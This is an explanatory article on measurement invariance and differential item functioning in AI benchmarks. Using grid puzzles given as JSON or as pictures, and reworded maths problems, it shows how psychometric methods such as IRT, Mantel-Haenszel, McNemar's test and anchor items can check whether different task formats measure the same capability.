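# Measurement invariance of AI capability scores across task formats and modalities

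## What does it mean for two versions of a test to measure the same ability?

A test has measurement invariance when test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to and whichever form of the test they take. The idea comes from psychometrics, the field that measures abilities and traits nobody can observe directly. Psychologists use it to check, for example, whether an exam works the same way for native and non-native speakers, or on paper and on a screen. It now matters for AI models too, because developers use scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) to describe what their models can do, and those scores often change when the same task is presented in a different form.

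Suppose a puzzle gives a model two examples of a small grid of coloured squares next to its mirror image, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids can be described row by row in words, written in JSON (a plain-text data format) with an integer for each colour, or shown as a picture. These are three encodings, or formats, of the same task, and the picture also changes the modality, meaning the kind of input channel. If a model solves 80% of such puzzles in JSON and 55% as pictures, its reasoning may be weaker on visual input. But the picture version may also test something extra, such as telling where one square ends and the next begins.

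### Three claims that sound alike

Calling the JSON and picture versions equivalent could mean that models get the same average score on both, that models rank in the same order on both, or that both measure the same construct, which in psychometrics means the ability a test is designed to measure. If three models score 90%, 60% and 30% in JSON and 30%, 60% and 90% on pictures, the averages match but the order is reversed. If they instead score 60%, 40% and 20% on pictures, the order is the same but the average is a third lower.

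The claim that two versions measure the same construct is the hard one to establish, because tests of different abilities can produce the same average score and also rank models in the same order. Large models trained on a lot of data tend to beat small ones at nearly everything, so a spelling test and an algebra test could easily put ten models in the same order and, by chance, give the same average.

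Research on human testing separates the claim that two versions of a test give comparable scores from the claim that they measure the same construct. *Web-based and mixed-mode cognitive large-scale assessments in higher education* defines test scores as equivalent when their rank order is unchanged and their distributions are comparable, and treats the fit of a common measurement model separately. In *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing*, Atalay Kabasakal and Gündüz (2026) similarly distinguish whether moving a Turkish foreign-language exam to computers left the construct unchanged from whether the scores stayed comparable. With AI models, even the rank order can change with the format. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the answer format often reversed the ranking of three small models on tests of bias,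 though bias is a tendency and not an ability.

### Ability as a number

An item is one question or task in a test. What an evaluator sees is a row of right and wrong answers to items. Item response theory (IRT), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) review in *Item Response Theory*, explains that row by a hidden quantity, the latent ability, written θ (theta), together with a few properties of each item. The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also known as the Rasch model. It gives each item a single property, its difficulty b:

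P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) are measured on the same scale in logits, the unit for the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. These log-odds equal θ − b. A model with ability 1 answering an item of difficulty 0 has odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of success. If the image version of that item has difficulty 1, the chance is 50%, so the model's expected score drops by 23 percentage points even though its ability is unchanged.

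The size of the drop depends on the model's ability. For a model with ability 4, the same extra logit of difficulty lowers the chance of success from 98% to 95%. So the gap between formats, measured in percentage points, can shrink from one generation of models to the next even if pictures have not become any easier relative to text, because the newer models score closer to 100% on both formats.

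The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a, which says how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

Chen and colleagues write the exponent as d + aθ, which comes to the same thing with b = −d/a. The three-parameter model (3PL) then adds a floor c for lucky guesses:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

Turning an open question into multiple choice raises the floor, c. With four options and blind guessing, c is about 0.25. For a model with ability 1 on an item of difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, the chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to 62.5%, again with no change in ability.

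All three formulas assume local independence, which means that once θ is fixed, success on one item gives no further information about success on another. Picture items could violate this assumption rather easily. If half the images are blurry, failures on those items will cluster for a reason unrelated to the puzzle. Psychometricians call score differences from such sources construct-irrelevant variance.

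### Invariance and its four levels

The standard formal definition goes back to Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. With X for the answers and g for the group, it reads:

P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

Measurement invariance means that once one knows the ability, knowing the group adds nothing to the prediction of the answers. The groups in this literature are usually groups of people, but in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) also count methods of data collection among the contexts across which invariance can hold or fail. An encoding can therefore serve as the group. They also warn against the common misreading that invariance means equal scores. Two groups can score very differently on an invariant test because their abilities differ, and invariance makes it meaningful to compare those scores.

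*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) treats differences between prompt variants mainly as a matter of reliability, like differences between two parallel forms of an exam. It reserves invariance for comparisons between humans and models or between one model and another, although a note in its checklist allows that systematically varied prompts may need it too. The reliability view seems right for paraphrases, since nobody expects a reworded sentence to test a new skill. But a picture in place of a table of integers may well call on a new skill, and a reliability coefficient would not reveal whether it does.

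Invariance comes in degrees, which psychometricians usually define using a linear counterpart of the IRT formulas. In this model, the score on an item equals an intercept, plus a loading times the ability, plus random error. The loading is how strongly the item responds to the ability, and the intercept is the expected score of a test-taker of average ability. For items scored only as right or wrong, a threshold replaces the intercept. The loading then corresponds to the discrimination a, and the threshold to the difficulty b. According to *Scale length does matter* (D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues, 2021), discrimination is the loading divided by the standard deviation of the error, and difficulty is the threshold divided by the loading.

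Each level in the table below keeps the demands of the levels above it and adds one. The permitted comparisons follow Leitgöb and colleagues.

| Level | What must match across versions | What one may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which ability | Nothing yet |
| Metric (weak) | Loadings, or discriminations | How ability relates to other quantities |
| Scalar (strong) | Intercepts, or difficulties | Average ability as well |
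| Strict | Error variances | The same as at the scalar level |

Configural invariance would fail for the grid puzzles if the JSON items all measured one ability while the picture items split into two groups, one measuring the ability to find the rule and the other the ability to read colours. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, such a failure means that the versions measure either different constructs or the same constructs through different items, and scale scores can't be compared in either case.

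Under metric invariance, one unit of ability means the same thing in both versions. A researcher could then ask whether ability rises as steeply with training compute on picture puzzles as on JSON puzzles. Concluding that models are worse at picture puzzles on average, which is the claim people most want to make, also requires scalar invariance.

Psychometricians disagree about how much the strict level matters. Leitgöb and colleagues say that it does not directly affect comparisons of averages or associations, and that most applied studies skip it. Wu, Li and Zumbo say it is necessary for comparing constructs at all, and Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions requires it. Much of the disagreement is about how the scores will be used. Random error averages out over many test-takers but remains in one applicant's score. A company choosing a single model based on one benchmark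 run is closer to the hiring case, so it should care if one format gives noisier scores than the other.

Full invariance is also rare in practice, at least in survey data. Many researchers settle for partial invariance, in which as few as two items with equal loadings and intercepts link the scales. The OECD relies on a version of this for PISA, its international test of fifteen-year-olds. In the 2022 round, some countries took the test on paper and others on computers, and the OECD justified comparing their averages by using a large set of items with common difficulty and discrimination. It still advises caution when comparing scores in reading and, to a lesser extent, science, because many of the computer items in those subjects had no paper counterpart.

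### When single items misbehave

A failure of invariance in one item has its own name, differential item functioning (DIF). Wyman and Zhang (2026), in *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures*, write it as an inequality between a reference group R and a focal group F:

P(correct | θ, F) ≠ P(correct | θ, R)

For the puzzles, R could be the JSON version and F the picture. DIF is uniform when the item is harder in one version by the same amount at every ability, as in the earlier example, where the picture added one logit. It is non-uniform when the amount varies with ability. Suppose an item has difficulty 0 in both versions, but discrimination 1 in JSON and 0.5 as a picture. A model with ability 2 then has an 88% chance of solving it in JSON and 73% as a picture. A model with ability −2 does better on the picture, with a 27% chance against 12% in JSON. The two curves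 of success probability against ability cross at zero. Uniform DIF is a difference in difficulty and breaks scalar invariance, while non-uniform DIF is a difference in discrimination and already breaks invariance at the metric level.

Psychometricians distinguish DIF from impact, which is a difference in ability between groups. Zeileis (2024), in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, explains that a difference in ability makes all the items harder or easier together, whereas DIF affects only some of them. His example is a first-year mathematics exam at the University of Innsbruck, which 729 students took in two groups, one right after the other, with partly different questions on the same 13 topics. Three items were harder for the second group relative to the other items, so comparing the two groups' marks was not quite fair.

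If the log-odds of solving each puzzle are exactly one logit lower in the picture version, an analyst cannot tell from the data whether the items became harder or the ability became lower, because θ − (b + 1) and (θ − 1) − b are equal. To separate the two, the analyst needs an assumption from outside the data, usually that a set of anchor items behaves the same way in both versions.

In practice, changing a test's format seldom shifts the difficulty of every item equally. *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* compared paper and computer versions of the test using data from Germany's 2015 field test. Tasks were harder on the computer in all three subjects, by 0.23 standard deviations in science, 0.14 in mathematics and 0.13 in reading (the reading figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero). The effect also varied considerably between items, most in reading and relatively little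 in science. Reading had the smallest average shift, so the averages alone would not have shown that its items were the least stable.

Item shifts can even cancel out completely. The table below is invented. It uses the 1PL formula and a model with ability 1.

| Item | Difficulty in JSON | Difficulty as picture | Chance in JSON | Chance as picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the red squares | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
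| 2. Find the axis of symmetry | 1 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 3. Name the colour of one cell | −1 | 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 4. Say whether two shapes touch | 0 | −1 | 73% | 88% |
| Expected total | | | 2.84 of 4 | 2.84 of 4 |

All four items have DIF, but the totals are identical for a model of any ability because the two versions contain the same four difficulties in a different order. The expected ranking of models is therefore also unchanged. *Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire*, a health research study, calls this DIF cancellation and uses two kinds of summary to detect it. The signed sum, which lets item differences offset each other, is zero here, while the unsigned sum, which adds their absolute values, is 0.76 of an item.

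The differences cancel only for this mix of items. If a developer shortened the test to items 1 and 3, the model would score 81% in JSON and 62% on pictures, and the developer could report a deficit in vision. A test with only items 2 and 4 would support the opposite conclusion.

### Can a test built for people measure a language model?

Developers have often reported large language models' scores on school exams, professional exams and intelligence tests alongside human results. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that such scores cannot be read as measurements of the trait the tests measure in humans until someone has shown invariance between humans and models. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor onto a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

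Psychologists build a test by defining a trait, writing items that should respond to it, and giving those items to a sample from some population. They use the answers to estimate each item's loading, which is how strongly the item relates to the trait. These loadings may not hold for a language model, because it does not come from that population. The trait may not carry over either, since theorists abstracted it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives. If invariance fails between humans and models, then either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if they have it at all. Invariance is necessary but not sufficient, because a test could work the same way in both groups and still measure the wrong thing in each.

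Similar average scores are weak evidence that a test measures the same thing in models and people. On personality questionnaires with a five-point scale, human averages in one reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Many such questionnaires score some statements in reverse, so a model that picks the same option every time can score near the middle of the scale, close to the human averages.

Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item personality inventory to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, should load on open-mindedness. In a human sample of 470, its loading was 0.60, which means that the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6%. But all hundred respondents were the same model with some randomness in its sampling, so the variation among them is closer to one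 person's inconsistency on retaking a questionnaire than to differences between people. Eighteen items had to be dropped because the answers never varied. Sühr and colleagues partly concede this weakness by calling the treatment of a model as a population disputable. The results don't show how the inventiveness item would behave across a hundred different models.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises similar evidence from Dorner and colleagues, who gave the same personality inventory to three language models. The models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, by as much as 1.5 points on the scale. Configural invariance failed because their answers did not fall into the five groups of items that human answers form, yet the usual index of internal consistency could still look acceptable. Lin concludes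 that comparing human and model scores directly requires at least scalar invariance, or its counterpart for thresholds. Whether tests of reasoning or knowledge fail as badly is a separate empirical question. Personality is probably an unusually hard case, since it is unclear what extraversion would mean in a model.

Sühr and colleagues point out that invariance may also fail between two language models, this time with an example about capability. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, has by their count 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who fine-tunes a model on legal texts and gains ten percentage points in law adds about 176 correct answers to the total, while the same gain in chemistry adds about 30. The gain in law raises the model's average almost six times as much, but it would be odd to say that the model has become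 more intelligent in general. Two models with different training can reach the same total by doing well in different subjects, and then the total does not measure the same thing in both.

There is some direct evidence of this kind of failure, though it again comes from personality tests. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examined models that answered a 44-item inventory in the role of particular people. When Qwen 3.5 Plus, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b worked from demographic information, each pair of models differed significantly in the loadings of 16 to 22 items. Metric invariance therefore failed for more than a third of the inventory, even though the questions and the type of input were the same.

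Sühr and colleagues would keep benchmarks. They accept the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's defence that benchmarks drive progress by ranking models in a stable order. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, accuracies shifted considerably but the ranking of models held up. This supports the claim that the order is stable, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark measures the intended ability. Sühr and colleagues also cite evidence that rankings stay stable only among models trained on the same data. Rival commercial models don't meet this condition, because each developer assembles its own training data.

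## How can this be tested when the test-takers are AI models?

To test whether the JSON and picture versions of the grid puzzles measure the same ability, an evaluator must put the same information in both versions, have every model attempt every puzzle in both, and score all the answers by the same rule. Each model should also make several runs. The evaluator can then apply statistical tests for DIF, but psychometricians developed these tests for large groups of people who each take one version of an exam once, so some of their assumptions fail for AI models.

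### Checking that the versions match

If the picture of a grid cuts off its last row, models will fail the puzzle for a reason unrelated to vision or reasoning. An encoding can also add information, as when a verbal description calls a grid "symmetrical" and gives away part of the solution. When a puzzle is given as both JSON and a picture, a short program can catch most such errors by reading the colours back from the image and comparing them with the original integers. Rewordings in ordinary language are harder to check because no simple program can confirm that two sentences mean the same thing.

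Thomas and Thomas (2026) found in *FormInv* that a few bad rewordings can change a ranking of models. They audited MathCheck, a benchmark that pairs mathematics problems with rewordings written by a language model. They flagged a pair if all four models in a panel solved the original problem but at least three failed the reworded version. This rule flagged 4 of the 129 pairs. The table shows the share of pairs that each model solved in both wordings, with and without the four flagged pairs.

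| Model | All 129 pairs | Without the 4 flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (1st) | 98.4% (1st) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (2nd) | 95.2% (4th) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (3rd) | 96.8% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (4th) | 96.0% (3rd) |

GPT-4o fell from second place to fourth because it had given the expected answer on three of the four faulty rewordings, while the other models had not. This is a small change, because the original scores were only one pair apart (123, 122, 121 and 120) and the gaps in the new ranking are nearly as small. But leaderboards often rank models on differences of this size.

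The rule misses incorrect rewordings that models answer as if they were correct. Reading 40 of the pairs by hand revealed four more errors. In one, "four times as old" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old, and the models still gave the answer to the original problem.

It also doesn't distinguish a wrong rewording from a correct one that most models find hard. In one flagged pair, the rewording changed 0.5 hours a day to 30 minutes a day, and all four models answered 2,100 where the key had 35. Thomas and Thomas blame the rewording for dropping the unit, but the models may instead have failed to convert minutes into hours. Applied to pictures, the same rule would flag exactly the puzzles with the largest format effect. It is therefore better for a person to read flagged items than to delete them automatically.

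Thomas and Thomas found worse problems in their own dataset, for which GPT-4o had reworded mathematical theorems with instructions to keep the exact logical content. They audited 15 rewordings from one family, which changed connecting words such as "if", and found that 7 were wrong. One stated that a number divides a sum if and only if it divides each of the two parts, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Models that correctly rejected this statement were marked wrong under the answer key.

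### Giving every model every item

The results of such a study form a table with a row for each model and a column for each version of each puzzle, ideally with no empty cells. If some developers test their models only on JSON and others only on pictures, differences between formats get mixed up with differences between models.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) encountered this problem with coding agents. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. Bulut analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold. Across all the runs, Bulut estimated that the language model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. In a subset of 35 runs where each model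 appeared in more than one scaffold and each scaffold hosted more than one model, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%.

The smaller scaffold share is more credible but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. For most runs outside the subset, the data could barely separate the two influences, so the split came mainly from the statistical model's assumptions. A study of encodings can avoid this problem by testing every model on every encoding, which is usually inexpensive because models can be retested without recruiting participants.

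The evaluator must also decide what counts as a test-taker. The Stanford AIMS Lab, in an online textbook on AI measurement, points out that for agents the test-taker is the combination of model and scaffold, since both affect the result. For the grid puzzles, that means keeping the tools, reasoning budget and answer-length limit the same across formats. If a model is allowed to write code to read a picture's pixels but has no tools in the JSON condition, the comparison is between two different test-takers.

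Scoring should be equally uniform, including the treatment of refusals, time-outs and answers in the wrong layout. Bulut recalculated each run's score from its task-by-task results wherever the run also reported a total, and found two broken files. A Gemini 3 Pro run that reported 69.6% had every task marked as unresolved. A similar bug in the image condition would look like a large modality gap, the difference in accuracy between text and image versions of the same items.

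Models also vary from run to run, so a single answer can't distinguish a reliable failure from bad luck. Thomas and Thomas therefore ran each item eight times with some randomness in the sampling. They counted a failure on a rewording as systematic if the model was right in at most a quarter of the runs. Among the theorems that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in their original wording, at least one rewording changed the answer for 37.5%, and the change was systematic for 35.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.8% and 10.6%, so very few of either model's failures were due to chance in sampling. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than both and may have different rates, but the same method applies to them.

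Finally, the puzzles' difficulty should match the models' ability. In the 1PL model, the information that an answer gives about ability is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* chapter explains that this is highest at P = 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 95% it is about 0.05, so an evaluator needs roughly five times as many answers for the same precision. Puzzles that every model solves in both versions provide no evidence about DIF. For the strongest models of late 2026, many older test sets are probably too easy to show whether the format matters.

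### Testing one item at a time

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is the most common test for DIF that does not require an IRT model. According to Briggs in *Differential Item Functioning*, the basic idea is to sort test-takers into ability levels, compare the two groups within each level, and combine the results into one number.

Suppose 50 weaker and 50 stronger models attempt the same puzzle in a text version and an image version. The numbers are invented.

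| Models | Text right | Text wrong | Image right | Image wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Stronger | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

For each level k, let A and B be the numbers of right and wrong answers in text, C and D the numbers of right and wrong answers on images, and N the total. The common odds ratio is:

α = Σ (A_k × D_k / N_k) / Σ (B_k × C_k / N_k)

The weaker models contribute 30 × 30 / 100 = 9 to the top and 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 to the bottom. The stronger models contribute 45 × 10 / 100 = 4.5 and 5 × 40 / 100 = 2. The ratio is therefore 13.5 / 6 = 2.25, so for models of similar ability, the odds of success are 2.25 times as high on text as on images. Without DIF, the ratio would be 1.

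Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company that runs the TOEFL and the GRE, converts the odds ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

For the puzzle, Δ is −2.35 × 0.81, or about −1.9. The minus sign means the image version is harder. ETS sorts items into three categories by the absolute value of Δ. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from the formula, and their reciprocals apply to items that are easier as images.

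| Category | Absolute value of Δ | Odds ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1 | Below 1.53 | Negligible, the item is acceptable |
| B | 1 to 1.5 | 1.53 to 1.89 | Moderate, use with caution |
| C | Above 1.5 | Above 1.89 | Large, use only if content experts can justify it |

The puzzle falls into category C. For comparison, Briggs applies the test to a 31-item mathematics exam taken by 755 female and 745 male students and finds three items in category B and none in C.

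An estimated effect can be large even when the evidence for it is weak. If all 200 answers came from different test-takers, the usual Mantel-Haenszel test would give a chi-square statistic of 5.1, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 20 models in the same proportions, the odds ratio would still be 2.25 and the item would still look like a category C case, but the statistic would drop to 0.5, which is compatible with chance. That result would not show that the versions are equal, because showing equality requires a separate equivalence test.

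Logistic regression answers the same question in a more flexible way. The analyst fits three equations to the answers on one item, where the version is 0 for text and 1 for image:

1. log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × ability
2. log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × version
3. log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × version + β₃ × ability × version

If the second equation fits significantly better than the first, the item has uniform DIF. If the third fits better than the second, the DIF is non-uniform, meaning that the effect of the version depends on ability. In the invented puzzle, weaker models lose 20 percentage points on the image version and stronger models lose 10, but the odds ratio is 2.25 in both groups. β₂ is therefore −0.81 and β₃ is zero.

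Mantel-Haenszel can mislead when the effect varies between weaker and stronger models. Suppose the stronger models had solved the image version 45 times out of 50, just as they did in text. The common odds ratio would be 1.8, a moderate effect, even though the ratio would still be 2.25 for the weaker models and would be 1, meaning no effect, for the stronger ones. The third regression equation may reveal this difference if there are enough models.

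Testing every item also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, the test will flag about 5 in 100 items without DIF by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the American testing organisation ACT, notes that when only around 5% of items show DIF, a sizeable share of those results could be errors. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real cases.

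### The same model takes both versions

The Mantel-Haenszel calculation above treats the 200 answers as if they came from 200 different models, but they came from 100 models that each answered twice. Studies that compare separate groups of test-takers do not have this problem. For example, *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, compares humans with chatbots, so no test-taker belongs to both groups.

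Giving the same models both versions of a puzzle is mostly an advantage for a study of formats. Unlike a person who has just solved the text version, a model that gets the picture version in a separate session will not remember the solution, so each model can serve as its own comparison.

The test for such paired answers is McNemar's test, which ignores the models that solved both versions or neither. If T is the number of models that solved only the text version and I the number that solved only the image version, the statistic is:

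χ² = (T − I)² / (T + I)

In the invented data, 75 models solved the text version and 60 the image version, so T − I is 15. If 20 models solved only the text and 5 only the image, the statistic is 225 / 25 = 9, which is stronger evidence than the 5.1 from the unpaired test. If the numbers were 35 and 20, the difference would still be 15 but the statistic would be only 4.1. These two cases look the same in a published table of accuracies, so researchers need each model's answer to each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these answers, partly so that researchers can check whether a benchmark measures the intended capability or an artefact such as formatting.

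The ratio T / I also has a useful interpretation. Under the 1PL model, with difficulty b_T in text and b_I as an image:

P(only text right) / P(only image right) = e^(b_I − b_T)

The ability θ cancels out, so the analyst can estimate how much harder the image version is without first estimating each model's ability. With 20 and 5 models, the ratio is 4, or 1.4 logits, compared with 2.25, or 0.8 logits, from Mantel-Haenszel. The Mantel-Haenszel figure is smaller because that method puts models of quite different ability into the same level, which pulls the odds ratio towards 1. Anything else that helps a model equally on both versions, such as having seen a similar puzzle in training, also cancels out. But if the training data contained only the text version, the advantage remains in the result.

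McNemar's test also works for a single model if T and I count puzzles instead of models. It then shows whether that model does worse on puzzles of this kind when they are shown as pictures. The test needs many puzzles but no other models. For three or more encodings, Thomas and Thomas recommend Cochran's Q test, which gives the same result as McNemar's test when there are only two.

Some simpler measures of consistency are easy to misread. The share of items that a model answers correctly in every version, for example, also depends on the model's accuracy. If errors were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would get all six versions of an item right 78% of the time, while a model with 86% accuracy would do so 40% of the time. Thomas and Thomas found a spread of 32 percentage points on this measure across nine models, but calculated that differences in accuracy alone would have produced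 a spread of about 40 points.

They therefore prefer the conditional inconsistency rate, which is the share of theorems answered correctly in the original wording that a model gets wrong in at least one rewording. On 43 theorems that every model originally answered correctly, the rate ran from 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a fairer comparison, but it counts only changes from right to wrong. A model that answers a borderline item correctly 70% of the time in any wording would fail 30% of second attempts after a first success. The eight repeated runs make such chance variation an unlikely explanation here. An evaluator without repeated runs should also report changes from wrong to right.

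### A model for the whole table

Separate tests for hundreds of items waste information, because they do not use what the items have in common. A mixed model analyses all the answers together. Bulut describes an agent's ability as the sum of a part for the language model, a part for the scaffold and a part for the particular pair. For formats, one can replace the scaffold with the encoding and add a term for DIF:

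log-odds(correct) = θ_m − b_i − γ_e − δ_me − λ_ie

Here θ_m is the ability of model m, b_i is the difficulty of item i, and γ_e is the average penalty for encoding e. The term δ_me is the extra penalty for one model in that encoding, and λ_ie is the extra difficulty of one item in that encoding. The δ terms show whether pictures are harder for some models than for others, and the λ terms are the DIF. The statistical model treats both sets of terms as random draws around zero and estimates their spread. It also pulls extreme estimates towards zero when little data supports them, which reduces false alarms.

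To test whether a term is needed, the analyst removes it and checks how much worse the model fits. When Bulut removed the term for pairs of models and scaffolds in the subset of 35 runs, the fit worsened by far more than chance would explain (χ² = 184.9, one degree of freedom), even though the pairs accounted for only about 5% of the variance in ability. With this much data, even a small interaction can be statistically significant, so the estimated spread is more informative than the p-value.

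That spread also determines how well one can predict an unmeasured score. In Bulut's simulations, when the pairs varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the model predicted the success rates of untried pairs to within about 5 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1 logit, the error rose to 14 or 15 points. If δ behaves similarly, a JSON score predicts a picture score reasonably well only when models differ little in how much pictures lower their scores.

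A large spread in δ would suggest that one ability per model is not enough. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) offers a way to test this for a pair of benchmarks, by comparing a 1PL model that gives each AI model one ability with another that gives it a separate ability for each benchmark. The same comparison works for two encodings. A single ability could still explain the results if pictures were harder throughout, because every item has its own difficulty in both equations. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* splits ability and difficulty into text-only, image-only and cross-modal parts, using the results of 24 vision-language models on three benchmarks. This helps with questions meant to require both text and an image, since models can sometimes answer them from only one.

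### Which results should one compare?

Every test for DIF depends on how the analyst decides that two test-takers are equally able. With human groups, analysts usually match test-takers on their total scores. In a study of encodings, matching this way can hide the effect the evaluator is looking for.

Suppose every puzzle has difficulty 0 in JSON and difficulty 1 as a picture. A model with ability 1 scores 73% in JSON and 50% on pictures. An analyst who matches on the score within each encoding compares the model's picture results with the JSON results of a weaker model, with ability 0, that also scores 50%. The two have the same chance of success on every puzzle, so no puzzle shows DIF. If the analyst instead compares the model's picture results with its own JSON results, its odds of success on every puzzle are 2.7 times as high in JSON, which gives each puzzle a Δ of −2.35 and puts it in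 category C.

Both analyses are correct. Matching on the score within each encoding shows which puzzles became harder by more than the rest, while matching on the model also shows the overall drop in accuracy. If one puzzle became harder by two logits and the rest by one, the within-encoding analysis would flag only that puzzle, while matching on the model would flag every puzzle but show a larger effect for that one. A report that "only 3% of items show DIF between text and images" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching method, because accuracy could still have dropped substantially on every item.

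Software can build in this choice without the user noticing. For example, the DIF function in torch-measure's *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* accepts one group label per test-taker. To compare two encodings with it, an analyst has to enter every model twice, as if it were two models, which discards the pairing.

### Choosing anchor items

Matching each model with itself reveals the overall drop but does not explain it. As the previous section showed, the data look the same whether the pictures made every item one logit harder or every model one logit less able, so γ_e in the mixed model could represent either change. An AI model has the same weights in both conditions, so whatever general ability the two versions share is unchanged. However, its ability to reason about pictures may well be lower than its ability to reason about text, and the equations don't specify which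 ability θ stands for.

Anchor items resolve this by assumption, and the results can depend heavily on which item is chosen. In the mathematics exam that Zeileis analysed, using the first item as the anchor made almost all the other items appear to differ between the two groups of students. With the tenth item as the anchor, only three did. The tenth item was the better choice because both groups had solved the same kind of equation system with slightly different numbers. Zeileis also tried a method that uses the data to select the anchor that concentrates the differences in as few items as possible. It picked another item but led to much the same conclusions.

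Selecting anchors from the data works when most items function alike in both versions, which is a risky assumption for pictures. Suppose five puzzles become harder by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 logits. With any of the first four as the anchor, the differences are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the analyst reports one bad item. With the fifth as the anchor, they are −1, −1, −1, −1 and 0, and four items seem to have become easier. A method that minimizes the number of differences will select the first solution, and the list of DIF items will not show the one-logit loss common to all five. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem of DIF analysis: if all the items are biased against a group, no score from the same test can separate bias from a real difference in ability.

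Many analysts try to correct the matching score by repeating the analysis. The lordif program, which Briggs explains, estimates ability from all the items, flags those with DIF, and gives the flagged items separate parameters for each group. It then re-estimates ability and repeats the process until the list of flagged items stops changing. This helps if a few bad items have distorted the score, but not if the whole set has shifted between groups.

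Evaluators have to use knowledge about the items to choose good anchors for encodings. They could include some puzzles whose picture version requires very little visual skill, for example with large cells and only two colours, and test separately whether models can copy those grids correctly. If the models can, it is reasonable to assume these items are equally difficult in both versions. If that assumption holds, a drop in scores on the anchors suggests lower ability, and an extra drop on the other puzzles suggests that those items are harder.

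Shared test-takers are a weaker substitute for shared items. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined how well a few AI systems can connect two versions of a benchmark. Costa fitted a line through the systems' old and new scores. A slope of 1 means the new version only shifts the scores, and any other slope means it also stretches or compresses them, much as when metric invariance fails. For the seven systems that took both versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, the slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39).

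Costa calculated that a study with six or seven systems would have an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a difference of 10% would take roughly 23 to 31 systems. The choice of scale also mattered. For six systems that took both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in plain percentages. The two tests also differ in content, so this result is weak evidence about format alone, but the gap between the two slopes is a good reason to choose the scale before looking at the data.

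### Few models, many of them related

Human exams have thousands of test-takers and perhaps fifty items, while AI benchmarks often have thousands of items and a few dozen models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how this difference affects item response theory (IRT). They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three common IRT models, and checked how well four estimation tools recovered the true values across 18,000 conditions. On large benchmarks, the classical tools sometimes became too slow or demanding to run. The faster tools could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. Bulut cites the study as warning that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item properties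 well.

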